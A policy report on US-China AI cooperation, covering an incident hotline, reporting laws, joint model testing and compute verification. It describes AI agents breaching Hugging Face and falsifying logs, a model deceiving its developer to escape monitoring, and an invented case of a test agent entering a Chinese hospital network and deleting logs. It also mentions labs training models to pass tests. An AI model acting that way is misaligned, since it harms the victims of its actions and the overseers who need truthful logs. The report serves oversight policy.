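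China has not taken American calls in several crises. The two countries have had a leaders' hotline since 1998 and a Defense Telephone Link between their militaries since 2008. Karson and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* reports that calls on the leaders' line went unanswered after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan in 2001. On 4 February 2023, after the US military shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who declined. The Chinese Defense Ministry said Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a call.

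Chinese leaders may want to agree among themselves before answering a call. Some Chinese analysts also compare crisis lines to a seat belt that encourages reckless driving, because the lines make it safer for American forces to operate near China's coast. In 2001 and 2023, answering would have meant discussing an American action that Beijing was publicly condemning. Beijing has been more willing to talk when it wanted reassurance. Ruhl describes reports that the American general Mark Milley used the military line during a war scare in 2020 to assure his Chinese counterpart that no surprise attack was coming.

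The risk reduction centres had several advantages over the Chinese lines. Treaties specified exactly what their staff had to send, the messages had fixed formats, and the centres exchanged them even in ordinary weeks. Officers could acknowledge a launch notice without making a political concession. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, draw on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which the US and Chinese militaries discuss safety at sea. They argue that such talks last if they are regular, narrow and useful to both sides. However, Beijing cancelled the maritime talks in August 2022 to protest against Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and they resumed only in 2024.

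### What companies must report now

A government cannot pass on a warning that its own companies have not given it. Existing laws mostly require victims to report incidents, and place far fewer requirements on companies whose AI systems cause the harm.

| Place | Who must report | Deadline | Main gap for a cross-border warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | Listed companies, about material cyber incidents in their own systems | Four business days after deciding that the incident is material | Break-ins that their AI agents commit elsewhere |
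| United States, federal | Operators of critical infrastructure, once a detailed rule is in force | 72 hours | Developers whose agents cause the incident |
| California | Developers of frontier models | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | Most incidents in which nobody is hurt |
| New York | Large frontier developers, from January 2027 | 72 hours | Not yet in force |
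| China | Network operators, about serious cyber incidents | One hour for critical infrastructure, four hours for most others | Probably, agents that harm only foreign networks |

No federal law requires American AI developers in general to report loss of control, and their agreements with CAISI are voluntary. The federal government does require incident reports for some products. Since 2021, for example, makers and operators of automated cars have had to report certain crashes.

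California's law, in force since January 2026, is the closest American equivalent for frontier models. It covers loss of control that causes death or injury, and some cases where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. Nobody was reported hurt at Hugging Face, so OpenAI's duty to report would have depended on the second category, including whether the falsified logs showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If the duty applied, the deadline would have been 4 August, more than three weeks after the attack began. California may pass such reports to the federal government, but no rule specifies when federal officials should inform a foreign government.

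China's rules require faster reporting but have a similar gap. Since November 2025, operators have had to report incidents above certain thresholds, such as a leak of more than a million people's data or a direct loss of more than five million yuan. An operator that does not yet know the cause can send the basic facts first. Providers of generative AI must also report illegal content, which is a different problem. Karson and Koh note that China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. But such a plan does not by itself oblige a laboratory to report an escaped agent.

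Paul Triolo of DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that both governments would first need systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Karson and Koh, who work at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, agree that domestic reporting is underdeveloped but would start on the channel now, because building both will take time. Starting now is better because the victim's government can send a useful question on the channel's first day, even if the operator's country has no reporting law.

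Washington and Beijing could leave reporting voluntary, which companies would prefer. They could also require a report within a set time after a company confirms an incident, or after it has reason to suspect that its agent has entered someone else's system. Early reports would often be wrong, but OpenAI's experience suggests that confirmation can take too long. Requiring reports within 24 hours of suspicion, and only when the system is foreign, would catch the cases that matter here without overwhelming officials.

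Support for better reporting extends beyond people who study China. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank ways of making AI more secure. Information and incident sharing came second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. The ranking was not specific to China, and some authors work for companies that sell AI security services.

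### When to warn the other country

Officials could choose from at least four triggers for using the channel, which differ in how they would treat recent kinds of incident. The first column of cases shows how each trigger would apply if the Hugging Face attack had hit a company in the other country.

| Trigger | An attack like that on Hugging Face | An intrusion like that in Australia | Criminals steal and spread a frontier model's weights |
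|---|---|---|---|
| An agent gains unauthorised access to systems in the other country (Triolo) | Yes | Yes | Not by itself |
| Serious physical or economic harm (Kyle Chan of Brookings) | Unclear | No | Not until someone uses the model |
| Danger to life or property that needs an urgent, large-scale response (Karson and Koh) | Unclear | No | Yes |
| A threat to national security (the American proposal) | Depends on who decides | Depends on who decides | Probably |

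Chan's example is an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A harm test like his produces few alerts, but by the time officials can measure the harm, the victim's government may already have blamed someone. Triolo's test triggers an alert earlier, because an unauthorised login is visible before anyone knows what it will lead to, but it could also produce many minor notices. The American wording is the weakest, since each government could decide that an embarrassing event did not threaten anyone's security.

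A sensible arrangement would require a written notice within a day whenever an agent entered a non-public system. The sender would mark it urgent if the agent was still active or had reached a hospital, power grid, bank or military network. The theft of a frontier model's weights would also require an urgent notice. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both countries' leaders, so the duty officers would need instructions on whom to alert at any hour.

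Sisson separates accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. Karson and Koh would go further and exclude from the channel any incident that one government blames on the other. That would protect the channel from accusations, but the affected government often cannot tell whether an incident was an accident or an attack. It should therefore be able to use the channel to ask about any intrusion, and move the matter elsewhere only when it has evidence of a state attack.

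### Who answers, and at what hours

Washington is thirteen hours behind Beijing in winter, so two offices that work from nine to five never overlap. Karson and Koh note that a call on the Defense Telephone Link needs 48 hours' notice, and the Hugging Face attack was almost over 48 hours after it began. The channel therefore needs someone on duty at all times. Covering one desk for the 168 hours in a week takes about five people, allowing for leave. Keeping both a linguist and a security engineer on duty takes about ten, which is a small cost for either government.

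Choosing an agency is harder. There are several candidates, but Asia Society found that neither country has one that combines testing skill, authority over security and access to its leaders.

- The State Department and CAISI could work with the Chinese Foreign Ministry and the Cyberspace Administration. This is Karson and Koh's suggestion. The diplomats know how to run a channel, and the other two agencies understand the models.
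- The Cyberspace Administration could lead for China, since it already receives incident reports and has quick access to the leadership. It is both a Party and a state body, and Karson and Koh would have it act in its state role.
- Bessent's and He Lifeng's staffs already run the dialogue, but this would tie the warnings to the trade talks.
- Each relevant agency could name an emergency contact, as Xiao proposes. This would be quickest to arrange, though a caller might ring the wrong agency first.

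The best start would be to use Xiao's contacts, then replace them within a year with one duty desk on each side under the first arrangement. Karson and Koh prefer civilian hosts because military links are more exposed to political disputes. The two militaries are negotiating their own memorandum on crisis communication, which would provide a separate channel for an incident involving an armed drone. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends a mixture of senior officials and technical experts for the AI talks, and the duty desks need the same mixture.

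### The first message and what it leaves out

A phone call is quick and lets the other side ask questions, but the listener may mishear a technical term or a tone of voice. A written form is safer, with a call straight afterwards if the matter is urgent. As on the 1963 hotline, each side could write in its own language. The form needs only six entries:

- when the incident began and when the sender noticed it, in universal time
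- the affected systems, and whether anyone is in danger
- the internet addresses, accounts and behaviour that the sender has seen
- whether the agent is still active
- what the sender knows, suspects and does not know about who operates it
- what the sender wants the recipient to do

Karson and Koh suggest basing a template on existing work such as the OECD's common reporting framework for AI incidents. Officials from both countries should fill in a practice form together before they adopt the template, because "active" might mean a running program to one side and a live connection to the other.

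Triolo thinks the channel's survival in tense periods will depend on how it protects sensitive information. The operator's government can usually leave out the model's name, how the company trained it and the software flaw the agent used. It must include addresses and account names, because the victim cannot clean up its network without them. A message also reveals something about its sender. If Beijing reports an intrusion within an hour, Washington learns how quickly that network's defenders notice one.

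The two governments could exchange only facts that both consider harmless, which is safe but may leave out important details. They could instead allow fuller messages and promise not to use them for export enforcement, sanctions or publicity, though the Commerce Department would find that promise as hard to make as one covering chip counts. Since 2021, Chinese law has barred people from sharing undisclosed software flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's maker, so Beijing may need to explicitly exempt the channel.

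### Receipts, reviews and test calls

An automatic receipt shows only that a machine is working. Norway notified Russia before launching a research rocket in January 1995, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crews. They thought the rocket might be an American missile, and President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was switched on. An AI channel therefore needs a human reply, perhaps within fifteen minutes, that names the agency handling the message. The reply should not imply fault. If no reply comes, the sender should contact the next person on the list and then the embassy.

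A first substantive answer could be due within four hours, even if it is only "we are still checking". Without a deadline, officials will wait until they are certain, and OpenAI took nine days to become certain.

The two sides could close an incident with a letter, a technical meeting or an outside investigation. A letter is enough for an intrusion like the Australian one. A serious case calls for a meeting, and the dialogue Godek and Elmgren propose would include consultation and review after incidents. OpenAI let outside organisations examine the Hugging Face attack, but Beijing would probably object to an American reviewer. A joint panel or one from a third country would be more acceptable. China's incident rules already require a final report within thirty days of resolving an incident, which would be a convenient deadline for both sides.

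Karson and Koh want regular non-emergency exchanges to keep the channel working. Hourly tests like those on the 1963 hotline would be easy to automate, but the staff would learn nothing from them. A daily message between duty officers would show whether both desks are staffed, and two surprise exercises a year would test whether the desks can reach a laboratory in the middle of the night.

### An invented case: an American agent in a Chinese hospital

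In this hypothetical case, an American laboratory is testing an agent's ability to do medical research. A configuration error gives the agent internet access, and it uses a stolen password to enter a hospital network in Chengdu, where it starts copying scans. The incident channel exists, and both desks are staffed.

- **Hour 0** (2 a.m. Tuesday in Beijing, 1 p.m. Monday in Washington). The copying slows the hospital's network. Nurses cannot open test results, and the night technician suspects a faulty switch.
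- **Hour 3.** A security engineer finds logins from rented servers in Virginia, and someone has deleted part of the logs. Doctors have postponed two operations. The hospital counts as critical infrastructure, so it has an hour to report.
- **Hour 4.** The Cyberspace Administration has the report. The American addresses suggest an attack, but criminals also rent American servers. There is no ransom demand, and the intruder has opened the same folder 400 times, which is odd behaviour for a spy.
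- **Hour 5.** Beijing sends an urgent form that lists the addresses and asks whether Washington knows who is using them. It does not accuse anyone. The Washington desk replies within ten minutes.
- **Hour 7.** The American desk has contacted the cloud company, which identifies its customer as the laboratory. The laboratory's night staff find that one test is still running.
- **Hour 8.** The laboratory stops the agent and preserves its records. Washington tells Beijing the exact minute and sends a list of every account that the agent used, including two that the hospital had not found.
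- **Hour 10.** The hospital confirms that the traffic stopped at that minute and closes both accounts. Test results are loading again.
- **Hour 24.** The two governments publish a short statement with the same facts in both languages. A technical meeting follows within the month.

The timing of the shutdown proves that the Americans controlled the agent at that point, but an attacker could also stop an attack on schedule. Their handover of the two hidden accounts is better evidence of an accident, since a spy who wanted to return would keep them. Suppose a Chinese official thinks at hour 7 that an attack is three times as likely as an accident. She guesses that an honest operator would hand over such accounts nine times in ten and an attacker one time in ten. After the handover, the odds of attack to accident change from 3:1 to (3 × 0.1):(1 × 0.9), or 1:3, so her estimate of the probability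 of an attack falls from 75 to 25 per cent. She would still want to see the laboratory's records.

The timetable is optimistic. If the agent had moved between servers and falsified the laboratory's logs, Washington might have had no findings to report for days, though it could still have said which companies it had asked and helped to block the addresses. Without the channel, the Chinese leadership would have received the Cyberspace Administration's report with only the American addresses as evidence of who was responsible. China's security services might then have started probing American networks in return, while the laboratory still did not know it was involved.

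Beijing would also want assurance that no American intelligence agency was involved. Governments rarely answer such questions, because if they deny involvement whenever they are innocent, a refusal to comment looks like an admission. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times, wrote that it was unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. Evidence from the laboratory can provide part of that assurance, and the American desk should offer it without commenting on intelligence operations.

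### How a channel fails

When channels between Washington and Beijing have failed, it has usually been because one side did not answer. A government may order its desk to stop answering in protest, or the duty officer may be afraid to reply without permission. Standing orders that let the officer acknowledge any message would remove the second cause. The two governments could also agree to keep the channel open whatever else they suspend, but Beijing could break that promise in a crisis over Taiwan. With a daily test message, a government would at least learn before an emergency that the other side had stopped answering and that it needed another route.

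Hospitals suffer ordinary hacks all the time, and if a desk forwarded each one as a possible AI incident, recipients would soon stop giving its messages priority. The urgent label should therefore be rare, and a sender should be able to withdraw an alert without embarrassment. But too strict a filter could miss a real AI incident, since the early signs of the Hugging Face attack may have looked like ordinary hacking.

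A government could also lie, for example by blaming an intelligence operation on a runaway agent. This excuse would become more believable as real accidents became more common, and the channel would give the government an official way to make it. Lying would be less attractive if the recipient demanded evidence that an attacker would be reluctant to give up, such as the hidden accounts. A long record of small, accurate notices would also help, because the recipient could compare a suspicious message with earlier ones. A government could also ask a question just to learn what the other side has noticed, so answers should cover only the incident described.

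Fear of blame can keep people from reporting incidents. In 2016 hackers took the data of 57 million Uber customers and drivers, and the company hid the theft for a year. In January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about a new illness, even though China had built a system after the SARS epidemic to report disease quickly. American aviation has a partial remedy. Pilots who report an unintentional violation to a NASA-run programme within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, though the protection does not cover accidents or crimes. Both governments could offer similar protection to laboratories that promptly report an escaped AI agent, and withdraw it from those that conceal one.

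## Testing models and checking claims together

An incident channel is useful only after something has gone wrong. Before that, each government would like to know how dangerous the other's models are and whether anyone there tests them properly. Bessent expected the two countries to compare testing methods, but the day after the Shenzhen summit he told CNBC that Chinese models used in cyberattacks were "dangerous" and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead, according to a Reuters report on AsiaOne. An official who holds both views needs a way to test models with a rival without making the rival stronger.

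### Four risks in four kinds of research

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) argue in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that the danger of working with a rival depends on the technical details. In one of their examples, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs in the early 1960s for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. A safer Soviet arsenal also made Americans safer, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. Existing rules for scientists usually cover who the foreign partner is and whether they have military links, but rarely what the research itself could give away.

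Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks of cooperating on AI safety.

1. The work could make AI more capable everywhere. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers, for example, improved both its safety and its usefulness.
2. It could help the rival more than oneself, which worries whichever side is ahead.
3. It could expose secrets about something other than AI. Researchers who estimate what AI hackers could do to a power grid need to know where the grid is weak.
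4. It could let a partner do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They then grade four areas of research against these risks.

| Area | More capable AI everywhere | Advantage to the rival | Other secrets exposed | Chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols and best practices | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
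| Shared research infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

A verification method might check a company's claim that it trained a model on a particular set of data. The two sides can agree in advance which claims to check, so neither has to learn much else. Two other risks are harder to avoid. Engineers who design a monitoring device for AI chips may need to know a lot about the chips, and a dishonest partner could build in a flaw that later lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws.

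Protocols record what both sides already know, such as how a company should decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. Their main weakness is that governments and companies sometimes use standards bodies to favour their own interests.

Infrastructure is riskier because it has many uses. A computing cluster bought for safety research can also train AI for better weapons, although partners who share the machines are more likely to notice. Evaluations pose a different problem. To learn how dangerous a model can be, a tester has to draw out its full abilities, and a partner can use the same techniques to improve its own products. For example, researchers found that telling models to "think step by step" greatly improved their results on many tasks. Tests of biological or hacking skills also require specialist knowledge, unlike tests for biased or false answers.

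Bucknall and colleagues conclude that rivals can cooperate more easily on verification and protocols, but they do not advise against the other two areas. Their grades measure only risk. Protocols score best partly because they need the least contact, and two governments could agree on dozens of them without learning anything about each other's models. The verification grades apply to developing the methods, which is safer than admitting foreign inspectors to a data centre. None of the 22 authors lists a Chinese institution, and a Chinese team might have worried more about joint work that runs on American chips and software.

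### Scoring one project

The grades cover whole fields, so officials still have to judge each proposal individually. Suppose the American testing centre, now called CAISI, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory want to build a test of whether an AI agent stays inside the systems it has permission to use, unlike the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Each task gives an agent an ordinary job on a simulated network that also contains a forbidden shortcut, and the software records whether the agent takes it. The table scores a careless and a careful version of this hypothetical project from 0 (no risk) to 3 (high risk).

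| Risk | Careless version | Score | Careful version | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More capable AI everywhere | The jobs are hard enough to be useful training material | 1 | Current agents can already do the jobs | 0 |
| Advantage to the rival | The shortcut requires real hacking, so each side sees the other's best methods | 2 | The shortcut is a password left in an open file | 0 |
| Other secrets exposed | The network copies one at a real laboratory | 3 | The engineers invent a network | 0 |
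| Chance to do harm | Each side runs the other's software on its office computers | 3 | Both sides publish the code and run it on isolated machines | 1 |

The official should look at the highest score, which falls from 3 to 1, rather than the total, because three zeros do not make up for a 3. The careful version is also less informative, because an agent that ignores a password in an open file might still break a lock when it has no other way to finish its job.

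A laboratory could also spoil the results by training its model to pass the test. To limit this, each side could write half the tasks and withhold some of its own until the day of the test.

### From publishing a test to sharing a room

Publishing test methods is the form of cooperation that requires the least direct contact. The British government's AI institute offers a free testing program called Inspect, and a Singapore foundation offers another called Moonshot. A published method shows which dangers its makers take seriously and how well they can measure them, but not whether anyone uses it. Developers can also train their models on the published questions.

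Americans and Chinese have already worked together in this way. In April 2024 the World Digital Technology Academy, based in Geneva, issued standards for testing the security of AI models and the applications built on them. The South China Morning Post reported that Ant Group staff had drafted one, and that experts from American companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta had helped write or review the two standards. In March 2026 researchers from the Safe AI Forum met scholars at Fudan University to compare the two countries' rules for frontier AI, according to China Focus.

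In the second form, each side runs the same test separately and the two compare results. This shows how the models score and how competent the testers are. Open-weight models are the best place to start, since both sides can run identical copies. CAISSI and the Shanghai laboratory could both test one Chinese and one American model, such as Kimi K3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, without asking either company for secret information.

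Suppose an American team and a Chinese team both run Kimi K3 on the same 500 tasks, and the Americans report 40 per cent while the Chinese report 46. The standard error of the difference is at most about √(2 × 0.43 × 0.57 / 500), or 3.1 points, so the gap is at least about 1.9 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap that large at most about one time in eighteen. The sensible next step would be to compare settings rather than accuse anyone of cheating, since one team may have given the model more time or a better prompt.

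Private questions also need a safeguard against changes. Before the test, each side sends the other a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from the file of questions. After the test, it hands over the file, and the other side recalculates the hash. If anyone has changed a question, the two hashes won't match.

There is no public record of the two governments testing models or checking claims together. Britain and the United States jointly assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in July, but as far as is known no Chinese testers took part. Werbach sees standard ways of assessing AI as a promising area for cooperation because both countries already have some. The American standards institute has worked on evaluation for years, and Chinese chatbots have to pass a licensing assessment. He suggests that cooperation could include approving standards under which one country accepts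 assessments made in another.

Testing each other's models is difficult even for friendly rivals. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models and published the results. According to *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), the two companies came close to an agreement to stress-test each other's public models in 2026. OpenAI and DeepSeek would have far more to negotiate than these two companies, which are both based in San Francisco and operate under the same laws.

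In the third form, both sides test a model together in one place. Each sees how the other's experts work and how they handle surprising results, and may get access to a model before its release. The American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in December 2024, but their countries are allies, and Chinese and American officials are not known to have done anything similar. The risk is that a visitor could learn how to get the best performance out of a model or find a weakness in the host's security.

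A secure enclave, a sealed part of a processor whose contents the machine's owner cannot read, could reduce the exposure. One side would load its model and the other its questions, and the enclave would release only the scores. Bucknall and colleagues report early demonstrations that protect test questions this way. But if an American company made the processor, Chinese testers would have to trust that the US government could not access the enclave, and Americans would have the same concern about a Huawei chip.

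### Who could run the tests

CAISSI began as the US AI Safety Institute and dropped "safety" from its name in June 2025. It has the technical skill but few resources. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, put its annual budget at 15 million dollars, against almost 90 million for the British institute. Yet American developers released 59 notable models in 2025, and British developers released one. Lee and Hedlin also point out that the White House accord of September 2026 seems to leave most safety testing to the companies themselves. A centre that can hardly keep up with its own country's models would have few people to spare for a project with China unless Congress paid for more.

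China has no single equivalent. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which China Focus translates as the China AI Development and Safety Research Network, would probably have to act through one of its members, such as the Shanghai laboratory. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment have described the association as a "loose coalition".

A Chinese institute can test any open-weight model, but it cannot order a company to hand over an unreleased one. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a Slovenian version of Lee and Hedlin's article, adds that many of the best-qualified Chinese experts work at institutes with no right to inspect a company's internal logs. The Cyberspace Administration has the power these institutes lack. It recently called for safety testing and safeguards against loss of control, and its officials have visited laboratories with colleagues from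 the state planning commission to discuss limits on releasing the most advanced models. Chinese institutes could therefore test public models with little help from the state, but any work involving unreleased models would need the Cyberspace Administration's approval.

A group of government institutes already tests models across borders. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and has been called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science since December 2025. The founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China was not a founding member and does not appear to have joined since.

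The network's first exercise was a parallel test of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, using the testing tools Inspect and Moonshot. The network could invite a Chinese institute to run the next test without offering it membership. Members would gain a partner that can judge whether a model's answers in Chinese are safe, which few of them can do well. The US government might object, since its 2025 AI Action Plan tells agencies to counter Chinese influence in international AI governance bodies.

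### What scientists from both countries want to study

The Singapore Consensus, which came out of the April 2025 conference, sets priorities for AI safety research, which it divides into three areas. Wired reported that participants came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

- **Development** means building systems that behave as intended. It includes the problem of stating precisely what people want from a system, then designing one that does it and does not do anything else.
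- **Assessment** means measuring how dangerous a system is. The aims include better tests of dangerous abilities, methods for estimating the risk of loss of control, and secure arrangements that let outsiders audit a model without stealing it.
- **Control** covers what happens after release, such as monitoring a system, stopping it, and keeping it from resisting when someone tries.

The document also identifies areas of mutual interest, where even competitors gain from sharing results. An official in either country can cite it to answer the objection that only foreigners want this research. However, the scientists signed as individuals and agreed only on what to study. They share a wish to measure loss of control, but a shared test is still a long way off, and letting the other country see the results is even further off.

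American and Chinese scientists are at least used to working together. Bucknall and colleagues found that since 2017 American AI safety researchers have had more co-authors from China than from any other foreign country, although most of their papers have no foreign co-author.

### Checking chips, sites and training runs

Anyone can download and test an open-weight model, but checking claims about computing power requires information about data centres in another country. *The Closing Window* proposed that the two governments exchange the locations of their major data centres. The exchange could later include chip counts and notice of large training runs.

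| Claim | How the other side could check it | What it could not rule out |
|---|---|---|
| "These are all our large data centres" | Satellite pictures, electricity records and visits to a few suspicious sites | Undeclared military sites |
| "This site has 40,000 advanced chips" | Power use, chipmakers' sales records and a count of a random sample | Smuggled chips stored elsewhere |
| "We will start a run of this size on Monday" | Power use during the run and records taken from some of the chips | Other runs that nobody announced |
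| "We have deleted the model" | Nothing reliable | Copies |

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft of a much more demanding agreement, written at MIRI, an institute that campaigns against superintelligence. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations, and would require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴, so the ban would stop a company from repeating work that DeepSeek finished in early 2025.

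Intelligence agencies and police would find the existing chips, and inspectors would at first have constant physical access to them. New chips would be easier to track because a few factories make nearly all of them. No one could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000, outside a monitored site.

A calculation shows why the limit is so low. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ calculations per second at 16-bit precision. If training uses a third of that, as DeepSeek's V3 run appears to have done, 16 chips need about three weeks to reach 10²² calculations and about six years to reach 10²⁴. A small hidden cluster could therefore break the lower limit but would take too long to break the higher one. A hundred such clusters working together over the internet would reach 10²⁴ in three weeks. Engineers cannot yet train the strongest models that way because the chips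 must exchange a lot of data, but the methods are improving.

Inspectors could look for forbidden training runs by checking a random sample of chips. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they are training, which inspectors could compare with the run the developer had declared. Suppose a forbidden run used 1,600 of the 50,000 chips at a site, or 3.2 per cent. If inspectors picked 100 chips at random, the chance of missing all 1,600 would be 0.968¹⁰⁰, or about 4 per cent. This calculation assumes that the chips keep accurate records, but today's chips are not built to keep such records. Either government could also suspect the other's chipmakers of tampering with the chips.

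Other things cannot be checked for now. *The Closing Window* points out that the weights of a leading open model take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive, so no inspector could confirm that a laboratory had destroyed every copy. A country might also refuse to open its military data centres, and inspectors could not tell from the refusal whether it was hiding a violation. Secret research is also hard to find, although few people can advance the frontier, and rivals might notice if many of them stopped publishing.

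Any fixed limit also becomes less effective over time. Better methods reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability by an estimated factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that takes 10²⁴ calculations today might need about 3 × 10²³ in a year at the slow rate. At the fast rate it would need less than 2 × 10²², only just enough to require approval. If the limit does not fall as methods improve, runs that produce equally capable models will eventually drop below it and escape inspection.

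Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would end the American lead, might leak sensitive information and has no political support today. They are right about the lack of support. In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump told other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reported. He could more easily accept voluntary notice of very large training runs, with no limit on the runs themselves. Each government would still learn something, because it could check the runs the other announced and would grow suspicious if a site drew full power for two months without a notice.

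### Trying out the instruments in 1988

The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar argument about how to measure nuclear tests. In 1974 they signed a treaty that banned underground tests above 150 kilotons, but the US Senate took sixteen years to approve it, and American officials accused the Soviets of breaking it. Soviet officials wanted to measure explosions from a distance by their seismic waves. The Reagan administration preferred a cable in the ground close to the bomb, which the shock wave crushed at a speed that depended on the size of the explosion. The cable gave a more direct reading, but it brought foreign technicians close to a nuclear weapon.

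In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union tried both methods on the same explosions. Soviet scientists measured an American test in Nevada in August, and Americans measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan in September. The two governments then agreed on rules for verification, and the treaty came into force in December 1990. Bucknall and colleagues cite the experiment as an example of technical work between rivals that helped advance arms control.

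American and Chinese engineers could copy the method on a small scale. Each country would host one harmless training run, perhaps of a model that translates weather reports. Both teams would estimate the computing power it used, once from the site's electricity use and once from records on a sample of chips. They would learn which estimate worked and what information it revealed before anyone argued over a limit.

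Checking claims about AI is harder than the 1988 comparison suggests. Both sides then knew that they needed to measure the size of the explosion. Nobody has found a similar measure of how dangerous a model is, and computing power is a poor substitute. The visitors in 1988 also came from countries that already knew how to build the bomb, so they learned less from seeing the other side's equipment than a competitor might learn from seeing inside a frontier laboratory.

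### How the laboratory exchanges ended

The second precedent involves China directly. From the mid-1990s the American nuclear weapons laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia worked with Chinese nuclear scientists on guarding and accounting for nuclear material and on ways to verify arms control. In 1998 the two sides jointly demonstrated such safeguards in Beijing.

In May 1999 a House committee led by Christopher Cox published a report that accused China of stealing the designs of American warheads and portrayed scientific exchanges as an opening for Chinese intelligence. Scholars at Stanford found errors and unsupported claims in the report, but the laboratory exchanges ended. In the most famous case of that period, the government charged the Los Alamos scientist Wen Ho Lee with 59 offences, none of them espionage, and dropped all but one. Cooperation on nuclear security recovered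 slowly, and a joint training centre near Beijing opened only in 2016.

Good technical work did not protect the programme once politicians decided it was a leak, and an AI programme would be open to the same charge. Its organisers should agree beforehand with both countries' security services on what staff may discuss, and keep a record of every file and visit, with a copy held by each government. The American side could then show the record to any committee that asks what the Chinese learned. The organisers should also begin with models that anyone can download, because it is hard to accuse a visitor of stealing what is already public.

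## Keeping code, models and conferences open to both sides

American and Chinese engineers learn much of what they know about each other's work without meeting. A programmer in Hangzhou may write software with PyTorch, a toolkit that Meta created, and read about new methods on arXiv, an American archive of free research papers. A programmer in Austin may download Alibaba's Qwen, a Chinese model, and build on it. This exchange developed without diplomatic agreements, but either government could interrupt it. A conference run from California interrupted it by mistake for four days in March 2026.

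### The shared layers

| Layer | Who controls it | How the two sides use it | What it carries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint servers | Cornell University hosted arXiv for more than twenty years; the Chinese Academy of Sciences runs ChinaXiv | Researchers in both countries post on arXiv, often months before peer review | Methods and results that the authors choose to describe |
| Software frameworks | The PyTorch Foundation, part of the American non-profit Linux Foundation | Most laboratories in both countries build on PyTorch; Baidu and Huawei also maintain their own frameworks | Working code, including engineering tricks that papers omit |
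| Model repositories | Hugging Face, an American company; Alibaba runs ModelScope | Chinese developers publish on both; China blocks Hugging Face | Models, datasets and download counts |
| Open-weight models | The developer until release, and nobody afterwards | Companies and universities in both countries adapt each other's models | What a released model can do |
| Benchmarks | The universities and companies that wrote them | Chinese developers report scores on American tests as well as Chinese ones | Comparable scores, with the weaknesses of tests that developers choose |
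| Conferences | Mostly non-profit foundations and professional societies | Chinese institutions now supply more papers to NeurIPS than American ones | Reviewed papers, personal contacts and job offers |
| Technical standards | International bodies such as ISO, where national delegations vote | Both countries send delegations to ISO's AI committee | Agreed terms and procedures |

American export rules generally don't restrict published research and open-source code, which is the legal basis for most of this sharing. If relations broke down, a Chinese company with a copy of PyTorch could keep using it but would lose updates and its say in the design. Huawei joined the PyTorch Foundation in 2023 and has an interest in making the software run well on its own chips.

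Code can convey more than a paper does. In February 2025 DeepSeek spent a week publishing tools it uses to train and run its models, including a library that speeds up communication between chips. An American engineer who reads that library can see how the company worked around the slow connections of the chips Nvidia was allowed to sell it.

Access is most uneven for model repositories. Chinese developers reach foreign users through Hugging Face, which most people in China cannot open, so users there depend on ModelScope or on mirrors of Hugging Face. allAfrica's *Kenya*, an opinion article sympathetic to Beijing, quotes Hugging Face's figure that Chinese models made up 41 per cent of downloads over the preceding year, among models whose country of origin was clear. It also reports that others have derived more than 151,000 models from Qwen. Automated systems can download the same model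 many times, so the 41 per cent share is weak evidence of how many people use Chinese models.

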